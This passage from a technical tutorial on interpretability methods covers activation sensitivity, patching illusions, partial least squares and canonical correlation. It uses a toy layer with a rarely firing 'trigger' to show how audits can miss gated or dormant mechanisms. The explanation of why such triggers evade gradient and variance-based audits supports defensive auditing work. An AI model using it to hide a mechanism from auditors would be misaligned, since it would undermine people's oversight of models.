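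where the covariance, standard deviations and correlation are taken over tokens weighted by p. Shafran and Geva named the factors and studied each of them. Capacity, σ_p(Jv), is the square root of vᵀJᵀFJv and measures how much the output moves at all. Responsiveness, σ_p(r), equals √(P(1 − P)) when the concept's tokens have total probability P. It is 0.5 when P is a half and 0.03 when P is one in a thousand. Alignment is the correlation between the score changes and the concept's tokens, and it can be negative.

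The experiments covered 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Another language model completed 304 sentence openings, once neutrally and once for each concept. A token counted as expressing a concept if it appeared in that concept's completions and never in the neutral ones. This definition is loose because it also counts any unusual word that appeared in the concept's completions by chance.

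To measure how many directions matter in a context, they computed the effective dimension of JᵀFJ,

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

which equals k when k eigenvalues are the same size and the rest are zero. The median was between 23 and 47 in the four models, or about 1% of the available dimensions. Some of this concentration must come from F. If only ten next tokens are plausible, F has at most nine sizeable eigenvalues, whatever J is. But the effective dimension also rose from around 10 in early layers to between 37 and 97 in late ones, and the output distribution is the same whichever layer one measures from, so J contributes as well.

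Mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions, and probe weights had 38% more. (These figures don't exactly match the 26% gap between mean differences and probes, presumably because each summarizes its own set of comparisons.) Both methods use only activations and labels, so they find sensitive directions to some extent without optimizing for sensitivity.

Responsiveness limits what steering can do without garbling the text. While the output stayed fluent, 94.5% of the probability an intervention added went to tokens already ranked in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary. For Llama 3.1, that is about 3,200 tokens, so the restriction is milder than it sounds. Random directions showed the same pattern, so it seems to come from the context rather than the direction.

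Alignment varied most from context to context. For each context, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that promotes a concept most efficiently. In most models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction computed in another context had at most 40% of the local direction's alignment, and under 10% in early layers. They also give a small example where the prompt is that box A is blue and box B is green, followed by a question about the colour of box A. The last position has more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but adding the mean difference for "green" has a 3.2 times larger first-order effect at the earlier word "green", where its alignment is 0.88, compared with 0.14 at the last position.

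They then steered with mean differences in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity alone cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness alone by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. Some drop was inevitable because the first-order effect is, by definition, the product of the three factors. But the pattern also held for interventions of realistic size, where the first-order formula might have failed. In another test, steering only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect beat steering random positions in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average.

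### Probes confined to sensitive directions

A probe can use any direction that separates its classes, including directions that have little effect on later layers. To exclude those directions, Shafran and Geva averaged JᵀFJ over the training texts for each concept and layer, took up to 128 of the top eigenvectors, and trained a probe restricted to their span. They call this a causal probe.

The median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 118% in Gemma 2, 57% in Qwen 2.5, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama 3.1. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. That drop is small compared with the steering gains, but it means about 50% more errors, which would matter to an auditor who relied on the probe as an alarm.

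The causal probes often only matched the plain mean difference, which requires no gradients. So the experiment is better evidence that ordinary probes fit directions the model doesn't use than that causal probes are preferable for steering. Shafran and Geva did not compare the causal probes with probes confined to 128 other directions, such as the top principal components, so some of the gain could come from fitting fewer dimensions.

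### Is sensitivity uniform on average?

Salfati seems to have reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-2. Salfati added noise along each of the 768 principal components in turn, with a standard deviation of 1% of the activation's length, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the next token. Averaged over tokens, the change was about the same for every component. If that is right, an auditor can't use sensitivity to choose among the components.

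Averaging over contexts could reconcile the two results. Suppose that each context has k equally sensitive directions and that these point at random in a space of d dimensions. The average of JᵀFJ over N contexts then has an effective dimension of roughly

1 / (1/(Nk) + 1/d).

With k = 30 and d = 3,584, the width of Gemma 2 9B, this is 30 for one context, about 1,630 for 100 contexts and about 3,540 for 10,000. Sensitivity would therefore be nearly uniform across directions when averaged over many contexts, even though it would be sharply concentrated within each one.

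But averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because the sensitive directions are not random. A fixed mean difference has nearly twice the capacity of a random direction across many contexts, which would be very unlikely if all directions were about equally sensitive on average. The causal probes also relied on an averaged matrix, whose top eigenvectors would have been nearly arbitrary in that case. However, half of the texts behind each average were about a single concept and the other half were neutral, so the contexts may have had more in common than ordinary text does.

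Salfati's test would also have missed a sensitive direction spread evenly across the principal components. Testing components one at a time measures only the diagonal entries of G in the principal-component basis, and these can be equal even when G's eigenvalues differ. In the four-coordinate layer, G has one sensitive direction, with eigenvalue 126. If each of the four principal components were at 60° to it, each would show a sensitivity of 126 × cos²60° = 31.5, and an auditor would conclude that all directions matter equally.

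There is also evidence that sensitivity differs between components. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved activations before layer 6 of the same model along different kinds of direction, on about 2 million tokens of text. Directions drawn to match the activation covariance, which lean towards the high-variance components, changed the prediction more than directions drawn uniformly at random. If every component were equally sensitive, the two kinds would have the same average effect, at least for small steps. In Quemy's experiment at the final layer of GPT-2 small, however, the highest-variance directions were less sensitive than random ones. The relation between variance and sensitivity may therefore change with depth, so a result at one layer should not be assumed to hold at others.

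### Choosing a fair baseline

Lee and Heimersheim were correcting an earlier experiment by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, which had seemed to show that the model responds especially strongly to its own features. The earlier experiment moved an activation x towards another real activation and, as a baseline, towards a random one with matching mean and covariance. The move towards the real activation had the larger effect. However, a move from x towards x′ goes along x′ − x, so it partly erases x. Lee and Heimersheim found that moves containing −x changed the output more than comparable moves without it.

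Their corrected baseline perturbs along the difference between two random activations, neither of which is the original activation. The advantage of real activations then almost disappeared, since differences between two real activations had nearly the same effect as differences between two covariance-matched random ones.

The covariance-matched baseline also changed a finding about sparse autoencoders. Researchers had described the autoencoders' reconstruction errors as pathological because replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's output far more than a random perturbation of the same length did. Against the covariance-matched baseline, the errors looked ordinary at layer 6, though the comparison varied at other layers. Feature directions changed the output more than uniformly random directions did, but not consistently more than the covariance-matched baseline.

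Contrary to Lee and Heimersheim's expectation, features from autoencoders trained on the model's output had no more influence than features from autoencoders trained on reconstruction. Features from sparser autoencoders had more influence, but Daniel (2024) notes in a forum version of the study that this could be because those features lie closer to the top principal components. Random directions are therefore too easy a comparison for any method that learns from activations, and Shafran and Geva's capacity figures for mean differences and probes use random directions as the comparison.

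### Sensitive directions that inputs never use

G does not measure whether activations vary along a direction. If we add a fifth coordinate to the example that is zero on every input, and give it a weight of 50 in y, the top eigenvector of G puts 2,500/2,626 = 95% of its squared length on that coordinate. An auditor who starts there will study a part of the layer that has never affected the output. Training may leave the weight in place, because removing it would not change any output and so would not reduce the prediction loss.

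From the audit data alone, an auditor cannot distinguish the fifth coordinate, which is dead, from a trigger that did not fire in that data, because both have zero variance and a large response. The auditor can therefore use sensitivity to list things that would matter if they happened, but needs another way to find out whether they do. Multiplying sensitivity by variance removes both the dead coordinate and the unfired trigger.

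### Patches that wake dormant pathways

The problem becomes harder to notice when an intervention supplies the missing variation itself. Take two inputs whose activations differ by Δ, and let g be the gradient of an output score. To first order, patching the whole activation changes the score by gᵀΔ, whereas patching only along d changes it by

(gᵀd)(dᵀΔ).

One part of d can supply the variation while an unrelated part produces the response. Toygar Tanyel and Serkan Ayvaz prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the best d bisects the angle between g and Δ and changes the score by ½(gᵀΔ + ‖g‖‖Δ‖). This is a larger change than the whole patch produces, unless g and Δ point the same way.

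If two inputs to the four-coordinate layer differ only in coordinate 1, by one standard deviation (10), patching the whole activation leaves y unchanged because nothing downstream uses that coordinate. Patching along the halfway direction changes y by ½ × 11.2 × 10 = 56, or 25 times the standard deviation of y.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is vulnerable to this problem because it trains a direction until patching along it produces a chosen output. Tanyel and Ayvaz applied DAS to 14 models at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as swapping the inputs. The DAS direction exceeded that effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could, typically by a factor of 1.6 to 3. When they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of swapping the inputs instead of producing the largest effect, the result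 differed from the target by a median of 3%, so the excess came mostly from the objective.

On GPT-2's two-name task, patching one direction had a larger effect than patching the whole component. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of that direction that the component's output weights ignore, the drop in the model's preference for the correct name shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the component's weights with random matrices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the component had learned to store anything there. Patching one direction could also change the facts a model gave, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this effect vanished once they removed the ignored part.

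In the same study, a gradient gave an effective direction. Earlier work had identified three attention heads that copy the correct name to the output. Makelov and colleagues took the gradient of those heads' attention with respect to the residual stream and patched along it. This reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 111.5%, compared with 123.6% when they patched the whole residual stream at that position. A reduction of more than 100% means the preference reversed. Removing the part of the direction that the heads ignore made little difference. The gradient worked because the researchers already knew which later component to differentiate, and because the path from the residual stream to the heads' attention is nearly linear.

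Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to the three-unit toy network, in which unit 3 carries the signal. The part of unit 3's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone retains only 20% of the effect. The direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as the real one therefore fails the test. Wu and colleagues argue that activations will naturally vary along directions that the next weights map to zero, so a faithful direction may well include some of them.

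They are right that the test fails in the toy network, and it fails more thoroughly than they claim. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction retains 40%, twice as much as the real one. If one first rescales the remaining part to length one, both directions retain 100%, because both reduce to the gradient. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the result worse. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in this network, since rotating its hidden units swaps the two directions' roles.

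This does not address the comparison with the whole component in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues respond to that comparison separately, noting that the patch changed the model's actual choice of name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so shifting the scores by nearly half is a large effect for one of them.

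Much of the remaining disagreement is about what a patch is supposed to show. The whole-component result is strong evidence that GPT-2 does not use this component to complete these sentences. A dormant pathway is still a real property of the model's weights, though, and it matters if the question is what the model could do on other inputs. Comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at least separates these two questions. By that comparison, even the DAS direction that Makelov and colleagues defend as faithful has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation.

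### Mechanisms behind a gate

So far the trigger in the example has been easy for gradients to find, because y is linear. Suppose instead that

y = h₂ + 5h₃ + 20·max(0, h₄ − 0.5).

The trigger is always 0 or 1, and the last term equals 10 when it is 1, so y is unchanged on every input. But the gradient with respect to h₄ is now zero when the trigger is off and 20 on the one input in 10,000 where it fires, so the trigger's entry in G falls from 100 to 400 × 0.0001 = 0.04. The top eigenvector becomes almost exactly (0, 1, 5, 0)/√26, with less than a millionth of its squared length on the trigger. With only four coordinates the trigger would still come second, but in a real layer many other directions would rank above it. If no audit input fires the trigger, its sensitivity is exactly zero, like that of coordinate 1.

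Attention creates gates of this kind throughout a transformer. A head multiplies what it takes from each token by an attention weight. When that weight is near zero, the gradient through the token's content is too, even if the head would respond strongly if it attended to the token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found signs of this in six small models. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction had an effect larger than the maximum predicted from the gradients, mostly because patching changed where later tokens attended.

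GPT-2's response to larger steps also suggests that local gradients miss some of a direction's influence. As Lee and Heimersheim lengthened a step, the prediction typically stayed nearly constant at first, then changed roughly in proportion to the step's length. A quadratic curve also starts flat, so this alone does not establish a gate. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) provides stronger evidence, since it found these plateaus around activations the model had produced but not around artificial ones assembled from autoencoder features. If the model is unusually stable around its own activations, gradients measured there will understate the effect of a longer step.

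Longer steps can open a gate, but they help only if they point in roughly the right direction. Raising h₄ from 0 to 1 increases y by 10, while raising it to 0.4 leaves y unchanged. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction has a typical component of 0.036 along the trigger, so the auditor would need a step of length 14 to reach the threshold. A step that long would probably disturb so much else that the auditor couldn't pick out the trigger's contribution.

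## Partial least squares: directions that covary with a target

Partial least squares (PLS) uses the values of y instead of its derivatives. It looks for directions along which activations rise and fall together with the target across the audit data. The gate that hid the trigger from gradients doesn't affect PLS, because it doesn't change y on any input. The target can also be a concept label that the network never computes.

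Herman Wold published the algorithm in 1966, and it became a standard tool in chemistry, where a spectrum may contain more measurements than there are samples. An auditor with a few hundred labelled prompts and several thousand activation coordinates has the same problem.

### The first component

PLS starts with the unit vector v that maximizes the covariance between the projection vᵀh, called the score, and y. With both centred,

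Cov(vᵀh, y) = E[vᵀh y] = vᵀc, where c = E[hy].

The vector c is the cross-covariance for a single target. Since vᵀc equals the length of c times the cosine of the angle between v and c, it is largest when v points along c. The first component is therefore

v = E[hy] / ‖E[hy]‖.

To compute it, an auditor multiplies each activation by its value of y and averages the results.

The squared covariance splits into three factors:

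Cov(vᵀh, y)² = Var(vᵀh) × Corr(vᵀh, y)² × Var(y).

The variance of y is the same for every direction, so PLS maximizes variance times squared correlation. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, place this on a scale that Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990, which maximizes

Corr(vᵀh, y)² × Var(vᵀh)^γ.

At γ = 0, variance has no weight, and the direction is the ordinary least squares one, which predicts y best. PLS is the case γ = 1. As γ grows, the direction turns towards the first principal component.

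PLS is also related to the activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues. Least squares predicts y with the reading direction r = Σ⁻¹c, so c = Σr, which is the activation pattern for r.

### The unread coordinate comes first

In the four-coordinate layer, c = Σw, and the entries are

c = (10, 4, 0.2, 0.001).

| Coordinate | Correlation with y | Standard deviation | Covariance with y | Share of the direction's squared length |
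|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, loud and unread | 0.45 | 10 | 10 | 86.2% |
| 2, ordinary content | 0.89 | 2 | 4 | 13.8% |
| 3, quiet and strongly read | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.03% |
| 4, trigger | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 | under 0.000001% |

Coordinate 1 has the largest weight only because it is correlated with coordinate 2 and varies five times as much. The score's correlation with y is only 0.50, lower than that of coordinate 2 alone.

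As with PCA, the ranking depends on scale. If coordinate 1 were a tenth of its present size, it would make up only 6% of the direction.

### Later components

PLS finds further components by removing what the first one explains and starting again. The centred activations form the rows of a matrix X, and the targets form a column y.

1. Set v to Xᵀy, scaled to length one.
2. Compute the scores t = Xv, one number for each input.
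3. Regress y and every column of X on t. The slopes are q = tᵀy / tᵀt for y and p = Xᵀt / tᵀt for the columns.
4. Subtract the fitted parts, replacing X with X − tpᵀ and y with y − qt.
5. Return to step 1.

Statisticians call the subtraction deflation. It makes the scores of different components uncorrelated, so the shares of y's variance that they explain add up.

After one round, the covariance of the activations with what remains of y is c − qΣv. Because v points along c, this is a mixture of c and Σc. Every further round multiplies by Σ once more, so the first K directions span the same space as

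c, Σc, Σ²c, …, Σ^(K−1)c.

Mathematicians call this a Krylov subspace. *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution* (2023) proves that PLS with K components is least squares with the coefficients restricted to this subspace. Solving Σr = c with K steps of conjugate gradients, a standard iterative method, gives the same coefficients when started from zero.

The later components therefore correct a single answer and need not correspond to separate causes. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026) gives an example with two inputs of variance 1 and covariance ½, where y is the first input plus independent noise. Here c = (1, ½) and Σc = (1.25, 1) are not parallel, so PLS needs two components although only one input affects y. After the subtraction, the second component is proportional to (1, −2). Its larger weight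 is on the input that doesn't affect y, and it cancels the weight that the first component wrongly gave to that input.

The same thing happens in the four-coordinate layer, where the second component is about (−0.37, 0.93, 0.07, 0.0003).

| Components | Variance of y explained by PLS | Variance of y explained by PCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 21% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

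Using y to choose the components hardly helps here. The variances are so unequal that multiplying by Σ returns PLS to the order PCA would have chosen, and the trigger still doesn't appear until the fourth component. PLS does much better if the later computation depends only on the trigger, so that y = 10h₄. Then c points exactly along the trigger direction, and the first component is the direction PCA ranks last. An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour should therefore choose a target as specific to it as possible.

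### Why the mean difference is a PLS component

Suppose y is a yes/no label, equal to 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise. Let π be the fraction of inputs with the concept, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations with and without it. The overall average is πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀, so

Cov(h, y) = E[hy] − E[h]E[y]
= πμ₁ − π(πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀)
= π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The factor π(1 − π) changes only the length, so the first PLS component has the same direction as the mean difference, regardless of how common the concept is. Steering a model with a mean difference therefore uses the one-component PLS direction. This may also help explain why Shafran and Geva found that mean differences move the output more than probe weights do. PLS favors high-variance directions, and in the middle of GPT-2, those affected the prediction more than random directions did.

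Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) also derive the identity in *Navigating Neural Space*, and they tested how well the mean difference recovers a known concept. They planted artificial concepts in images, such as a timestamp on 1% of melanoma photographs, and took the change in activations between versions with and without the concept as the true direction. The mean difference was closer to this direction than a linear classifier's weights were, at all 13 convolutional layers of an image network and on three datasets, although the classifier separated the images better. The closer alignment is partly expected, because a mean difference estimates an average change of this kind.

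### When the pull towards variance helps

Least squares inverts Σ, which magnifies sampling noise along directions where activations barely vary, and Σ has no inverse when there are more coordinates than inputs. PLS avoids the inversion. As *PLS* (2014) recounts, De Jong proved in 1995 that the coefficient vector gets longer with each added component, so stopping early keeps the coefficients small. According to *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (2026), least squares is a poor estimator in high dimensions, and the error of PLS can fall and then rise as added components bring it closer to least squares. An auditor should therefore choose the number of components on held-out data.

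Fel and colleagues tested how much weight variance should get, using photographs in which the type of bird always matched the background. A classifier trained on such images can learn to identify the background instead of the bird. To prevent this, they penalized the classifier for relying on a direction that represented the background, and varied γ to choose that direction. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

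With the least-squares direction, accuracy was only 61–63%. It rose quickly as γ increased, stayed roughly level between 1 and 2, and fell once the direction turned towards the first principal component. The best γ for a nonlinear classifier was around 1.5, but accuracy there was only about 1.5 points higher than with the mean difference. The paper's explanation is that a classifier would mostly exploit high-variance background directions, while least squares may select low-variance ones and leave the high-variance ones available to the classifier. This is good evidence that favouring high-variance directions somewhat helps block a shortcut, though the experiment used only one dataset and one kind of penalty.

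The pull also keeps interventions realistic. The vector c / Var(y) is the average change in the activation when y rises by one unit. In the four-coordinate layer, moving along c far enough to raise y by one standard deviation shifts no coordinate by more than 0.89 of its own standard deviation. Moving along the most sensitive direction produces the same rise with a step 1/24 as long, but it sets the trigger to about 0.18, a value the trigger never takes.

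### When it misleads

Coordinate 1 still accounts for 86% of the squared length of that intervention along c. Changing coordinate 1 has no effect on y, but it would disturb any other computation that uses coordinate 1. Steering along a PLS direction can therefore have side effects even when it controls the target as intended.

Another problem with patching is that swapping the first component between two random inputs shifts y about twice as far, in root mean square, as swapping the entire activation. The extra variation comes from the unread coordinate, an effect Makelov and colleagues warned about.

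Better audit data can remove both problems. Fel and colleagues assume that the concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate the direction, as it would in a balanced set of contrasting examples. If an auditor chose inputs on which coordinates 1 and 2 were uncorrelated, c would become (0, 4, 0.2, 0.001) and the unread coordinate would no longer contribute. To do this, the auditor must know or guess which confounders to balance.

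Small samples can produce the same error even when coordinate 1 and y are uncorrelated. If y = 10h₄, the true covariance with y is zero for coordinate 1 and 0.001 for the trigger. In a sample of n inputs, the measured covariance of coordinate 1 has a standard error of 10 × 0.1 / √n = 1/√n. The auditor would need a million inputs to bring this standard error down to 0.001, the size of the trigger's covariance. With ten thousand inputs, the first component would probably point almost entirely along coordinate 1.

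*On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* shows this bias in simulations. With few samples, PLS directions were far from the true ones but similar from one dataset to the next, because they all leaned towards the first principal component. Getting the same direction from fresh prompts is therefore weak evidence that the direction is right.

In *Static and dynamic fMRI-derived functional connectomes represent largely similar information*, a study of brain scans and behaviour, PLS mostly picked out what varied most in the behavioural data. The behavioural loadings, which give each variable's relation to the PLS component, correlated at about 1.00 with the first principal component of that data. The correlation between brain and behaviour was weak, at 0.15–0.20 in the training data and 0–0.05 in new data. Massive activations could cause a similar failure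 in language models.

### Birth years and other numbers in Llama 2

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) is an early application of partial least squares to language models. Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2, a 2023 model family, questions such as what year Karl Popper was born. For each of six numeric properties, they collected activations for 1,000 well-known people or places, at the last token of the name and about 30% of the way through the layers. The target was the number the model gave, whether or not it was correct.

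In the 13-billion-parameter model, PLS with seven components explained 91% of the variance in birth years. The best fit explained at least 79% of the variance for every property except elevation, where it explained 43%. Across four models, two to six components were enough to reach 95% of the best fit. Earlier work by Gurnee and Tegmark used 50 to 100 principal components for similar properties. Shuffling the targets or replacing the activations with random vectors eliminated the fit, so simple overfitting is an unlikely explanation.

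Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the model stores these numbers in low-dimensional subspaces with more than one dimension. The regressions cannot show that there is more than one dimension, because the coefficients of a linear formula that predicts a number from the activation define a single direction, however many components PLS needs to find it. The number of components depends on the correlations among the activations as well as on the target, as the two-input example illustrates. The comparison with PCA also slightly favors PLS, because PLS uses the target values to choose its components.

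Heinzerling and Inui used patching experiments to test whether PLS directions affect the model's output. They added multiples of a single PLS direction to the activations for 100 held-out names, over five layers and up to four tokens, then measured the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the number the model gave.

| Property | Rank correlation between edit size and answer |
|---|---|
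| Elevation | 0.88 |
| Birth year | 0.84 |
| Population | 0.65 |
| Longitude | 0.55 |

Elevation was the hardest property to predict but among the easiest to control, so how well a direction predicts a property is a poor guide to how well it will steer. The order of the components is not a reliable guide either. For Karl Popper's birth year, the first component scored 0.91 and the fifth 0.98. A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee sensible answers, because it ignores how much the answers change. Patching along the population direction gave a rank correlation of 0.98 for Zittau, a German town, but raised its stated population from 40,000 to 7.5 billion.

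The edits also changed answers about other properties. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for unrelated ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the two averages were closer, at 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use shared directions for small and large quantities in general. Some side effects are reasonable, since someone born later should usually die later, and birth-year edits shifted death years with a correlation of 0.68. But PLS would produce side effects even if the model kept the properties separate, because c includes every direction that covaries with the target. These experiments do not show whether the side effects come from shared directions in the model or from PLS.

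### When PCA finds the same direction

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, studied how a model keeps track of which object is in which box. A typical prompt lists seven pairs, beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then asks what Box Z contains. They searched the activations at the queried box's name for directions that encode the box's position in the list. The first principal component and the first PLS component each predicted this position almost perfectly.

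Moving the activation of the first box one step along the principal component made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee". Further steps tended to select objects later in the list, with some repeats and skips. Dai and colleagues also put filler words before the list, which moved every box to a later token position. The component still tracked the order of the boxes and had almost no correlation with the amount of filler, so it did not simply track token position.

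They offer no theory of why PCA works here, but the design of the prompts probably explains it. Every prompt follows the same template, and the boxes and objects are shuffled, so place in the list is the main thing that changes systematically. Suppose that

h = yu + e,

where y is the place in the list, u is a unit vector and e is independent noise with variance s² in every direction. Then

Σ = Var(y)uuᵀ + s²I and c = Var(y)u.

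The top eigenvector of Σ is u, and c also points along u, so PCA and PLS must agree. Their agreement follows from the controlled inputs, so it does not count as two independent confirmations.

The birth-year prompts also follow a template, but the people named differ in profession, nationality, fame and much else that the model may represent at the same token. Birth year is only one of many sources of variance, so PCA needs far more components to capture it. An auditor who can write prompts that vary only the quantity of interest may not need PLS, but ordinary text will rarely isolate a quantity in this way.

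### Testing whether a component is real

PLS returns a direction for any target, even random numbers, so an auditor needs a test for whether a component reflects more than chance. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki propose splitting the data in half at random, fitting one component on one half, and correlating its predictions with y on the other. They repeat this over many splits and compute a t-statistic from the average correlation, correcting for the overlap between splits.

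They recommend this version when there are at least 25 inputs and the first principal component of the standardized data accounts for at most a third of the variance. Otherwise they use a permutation test, which keeps the splits fixed, shuffles y many times and counts how often the shuffled data do as well as the real data. Its false-alarm rate is exact if the inputs are independent. Tokens from the same prompt are not independent, so an auditor should probably use one activation per prompt.

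To test later components, they deflate the data and continue in order until a component fails. For a version with a single split, they prove a limit on the chance of keeping any component that is only noise. For repeated splits, they rely on simulations. They ran the tests on word embeddings and chemical spectra, but not on activations from deep networks.

A component can be highly statistically significant yet improve prediction very little. In a model that predicted how pleasant people find English words, the third component had a p-value of about 10⁻²⁴ but raised the explained variance only from 60.1% to 61.9%.

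Passing the test doesn't identify a cause either. In one simulation, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki planted a suppressor, a variable that improves predictions by cancelling irrelevant variation in another. They fitted two components and rotated them to make them easier to interpret. The second axis barely resembled the suppressor, with a cosine similarity between 0.04 and 0.29, but it passed the test in 80–100% of runs because it improved predictions by correcting the first. A direction can also pass when the network doesn't use it at all. For example, coordinate 1 of the four-coordinate layer would almost certainly pass with a few hundred inputs.

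## Canonical correlation: directions that correlate most with a target

Partial least squares (PLS) weights squared correlation by activation variance, so the unread coordinate dominated its first component. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, maximizes correlation regardless of variance. CCA solves the four-coordinate example completely given unlimited data, but it is much less stable than PLS when data is limited, because it has to estimate how activations vary along every direction, including those along which they hardly vary.

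### Whitening both sides

Suppose the target y has m coordinates, centred, with covariance matrix Σ_y. CCA looks for a direction r in activation space and a direction s in target space whose scores have the highest correlation:

Corr(rᵀh, sᵀy) = rᵀCs / √(rᵀΣr × sᵀΣ_y s),

where C is the cross-covariance. Whitening simplifies the denominator. Setting u = Σ^(1/2)r and v = Σ_y^(1/2)s gives

Corr(rᵀh, sᵀy) = uᵀKv / (‖u‖‖v‖), with K = Σ^(−1/2) C Σ_y^(−1/2),

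so K is the cross-covariance of the whitened activations with the whitened targets. The singular value decomposition writes K as a sum of terms ρᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, in which the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, the vᵢ are too, and the ρᵢ run from largest to smallest. The highest possible correlation is ρ₁, at u₁ and v₁. Mapping these back to the original spaces gives the first canonical pair:

r₁ = Σ^(−1/2)u₁ and s₁ = Σ_y^(−1/2)v₁.

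Each later term gives another pair, whose scores are uncorrelated with those of every earlier pair. There are at most min(d, m) pairs.

Rescaling the activations doesn't change the scores. If coordinate 1 were a tenth of its present size, its weight in r would be ten times larger and rᵀh would stay the same. The same holds for any invertible linear mixing of the coordinates: if h becomes Mh, then r becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀr. Rescaling does change the principal components, the PLS components and the most sensitive direction.

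CCA ignores the scale of the target too, which can be a problem when the target is a later layer. Suppose one coordinate of that layer holds y plus some noise, and another holds an exact copy of coordinate 1 at a thousandth of its size. The first canonical pair is then coordinate 1 and its copy, with a correlation of 1. This is likely in a residual stream, where the highest canonical correlations between two layers may come from quantities that the stream carried forward unchanged, whether or not anything used them.

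### One score, or one yes/no label

With a single target, K is just a vector, and there is only one canonical direction:

r ∝ Σ⁻¹c, with c = E[hy].

The direction that correlates most with y is the least-squares direction, which PLS matches only once it has used all its components. The canonical correlation is the square root of the share of y's variance that a linear formula can explain.

If y is a yes/no label, c points along the mean difference Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀, as it does in PLS. Write π for the fraction of inputs with the concept and Σ_W for the covariance within the two classes, averaged in proportion to their size. The total covariance is then

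Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by Σ_W⁻¹Δμ gives

ΣΣ_W⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π)D²)Δμ, where D² = ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ.

The bracket is a number, so Σ⁻¹Δμ and Σ_W⁻¹Δμ point the same way. This direction, called the Fisher discriminant, maximizes the squared gap between the class averages relative to the variance within the classes. D is the gap along this direction, measured in within-class standard deviations.

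The optimal classifier in Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example is a Fisher discriminant. The within-class variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30, so Σ_W⁻¹Δμ is proportional to (1, 2).

The squared canonical correlation with a label is

ρ² = π(1 − π)D² / (1 + π(1 − π)D²).

For the two-channel example, D² is 21.4 and π is a half, so ρ is 0.92. But ρ is only 0.10 for a concept that appears on one input in 10,000 and whose class averages lie ten standard deviations apart, even though a threshold would hardly ever misclassify an input. Canonical correlations therefore understate how well a direction detects something rare. An auditor who analyses many labels at once and ranks the directions by correlation would put those for rare concepts near the bottom.

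### The example, with exact covariances

In the four-coordinate layer c = Σw, so

r ∝ Σ⁻¹Σw = w = (0, 1, 5, 10).

Coordinate 1 gets a weight of exactly zero, even though its correlation with y is 0.45. Inverting Σ removes the part of that correlation that coordinate 2 accounts for, which here is all of it.

Scaled to length one, w is also the top eigenvector of G, so CCA finds the most sensitive direction without gradients. As with PLS, the gate that hid the trigger from gradients does not affect the result. But a coordinate that is always zero makes Σ impossible to invert, and no amount of data in which it is always zero could show how strongly the later computation would respond to it.

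### What limited data do to the weights

Suppose now that y also contains noise with variance 1, perhaps from what the model computes at other tokens, and that the auditor estimates the weights from n inputs. The standard error of a weight is about

1 / (s√n),

where s is the standard deviation left in that coordinate once the other coordinates have predicted as much of it as they can.

| Coordinate | True weight | Standard error, 10,000 inputs | Standard error, 100 inputs |
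|---|---|---|---|
| 1, loud and unread | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2, ordinary content | 1 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 3, quiet and strongly read | 5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 4, trigger | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The formula is a poor approximation for the trigger because it assumes that the trigger's variance in the sample is close to its true variance. In 10,000 inputs, the trigger fires once on average. If it fires k times, the standard error is about 1/√k. In 37% of samples it never fires, so the data contain no information about its weight. In another 37% it fires once. The fit then matches that input exactly, so the trigger's estimated weight includes the effect of anything else unusual about the input, and the auditor has no residual that would reveal the error. With 100 inputs, the trigger never fires in 99% of samples, so the formula's standard error of 10 describes hardly any of them.

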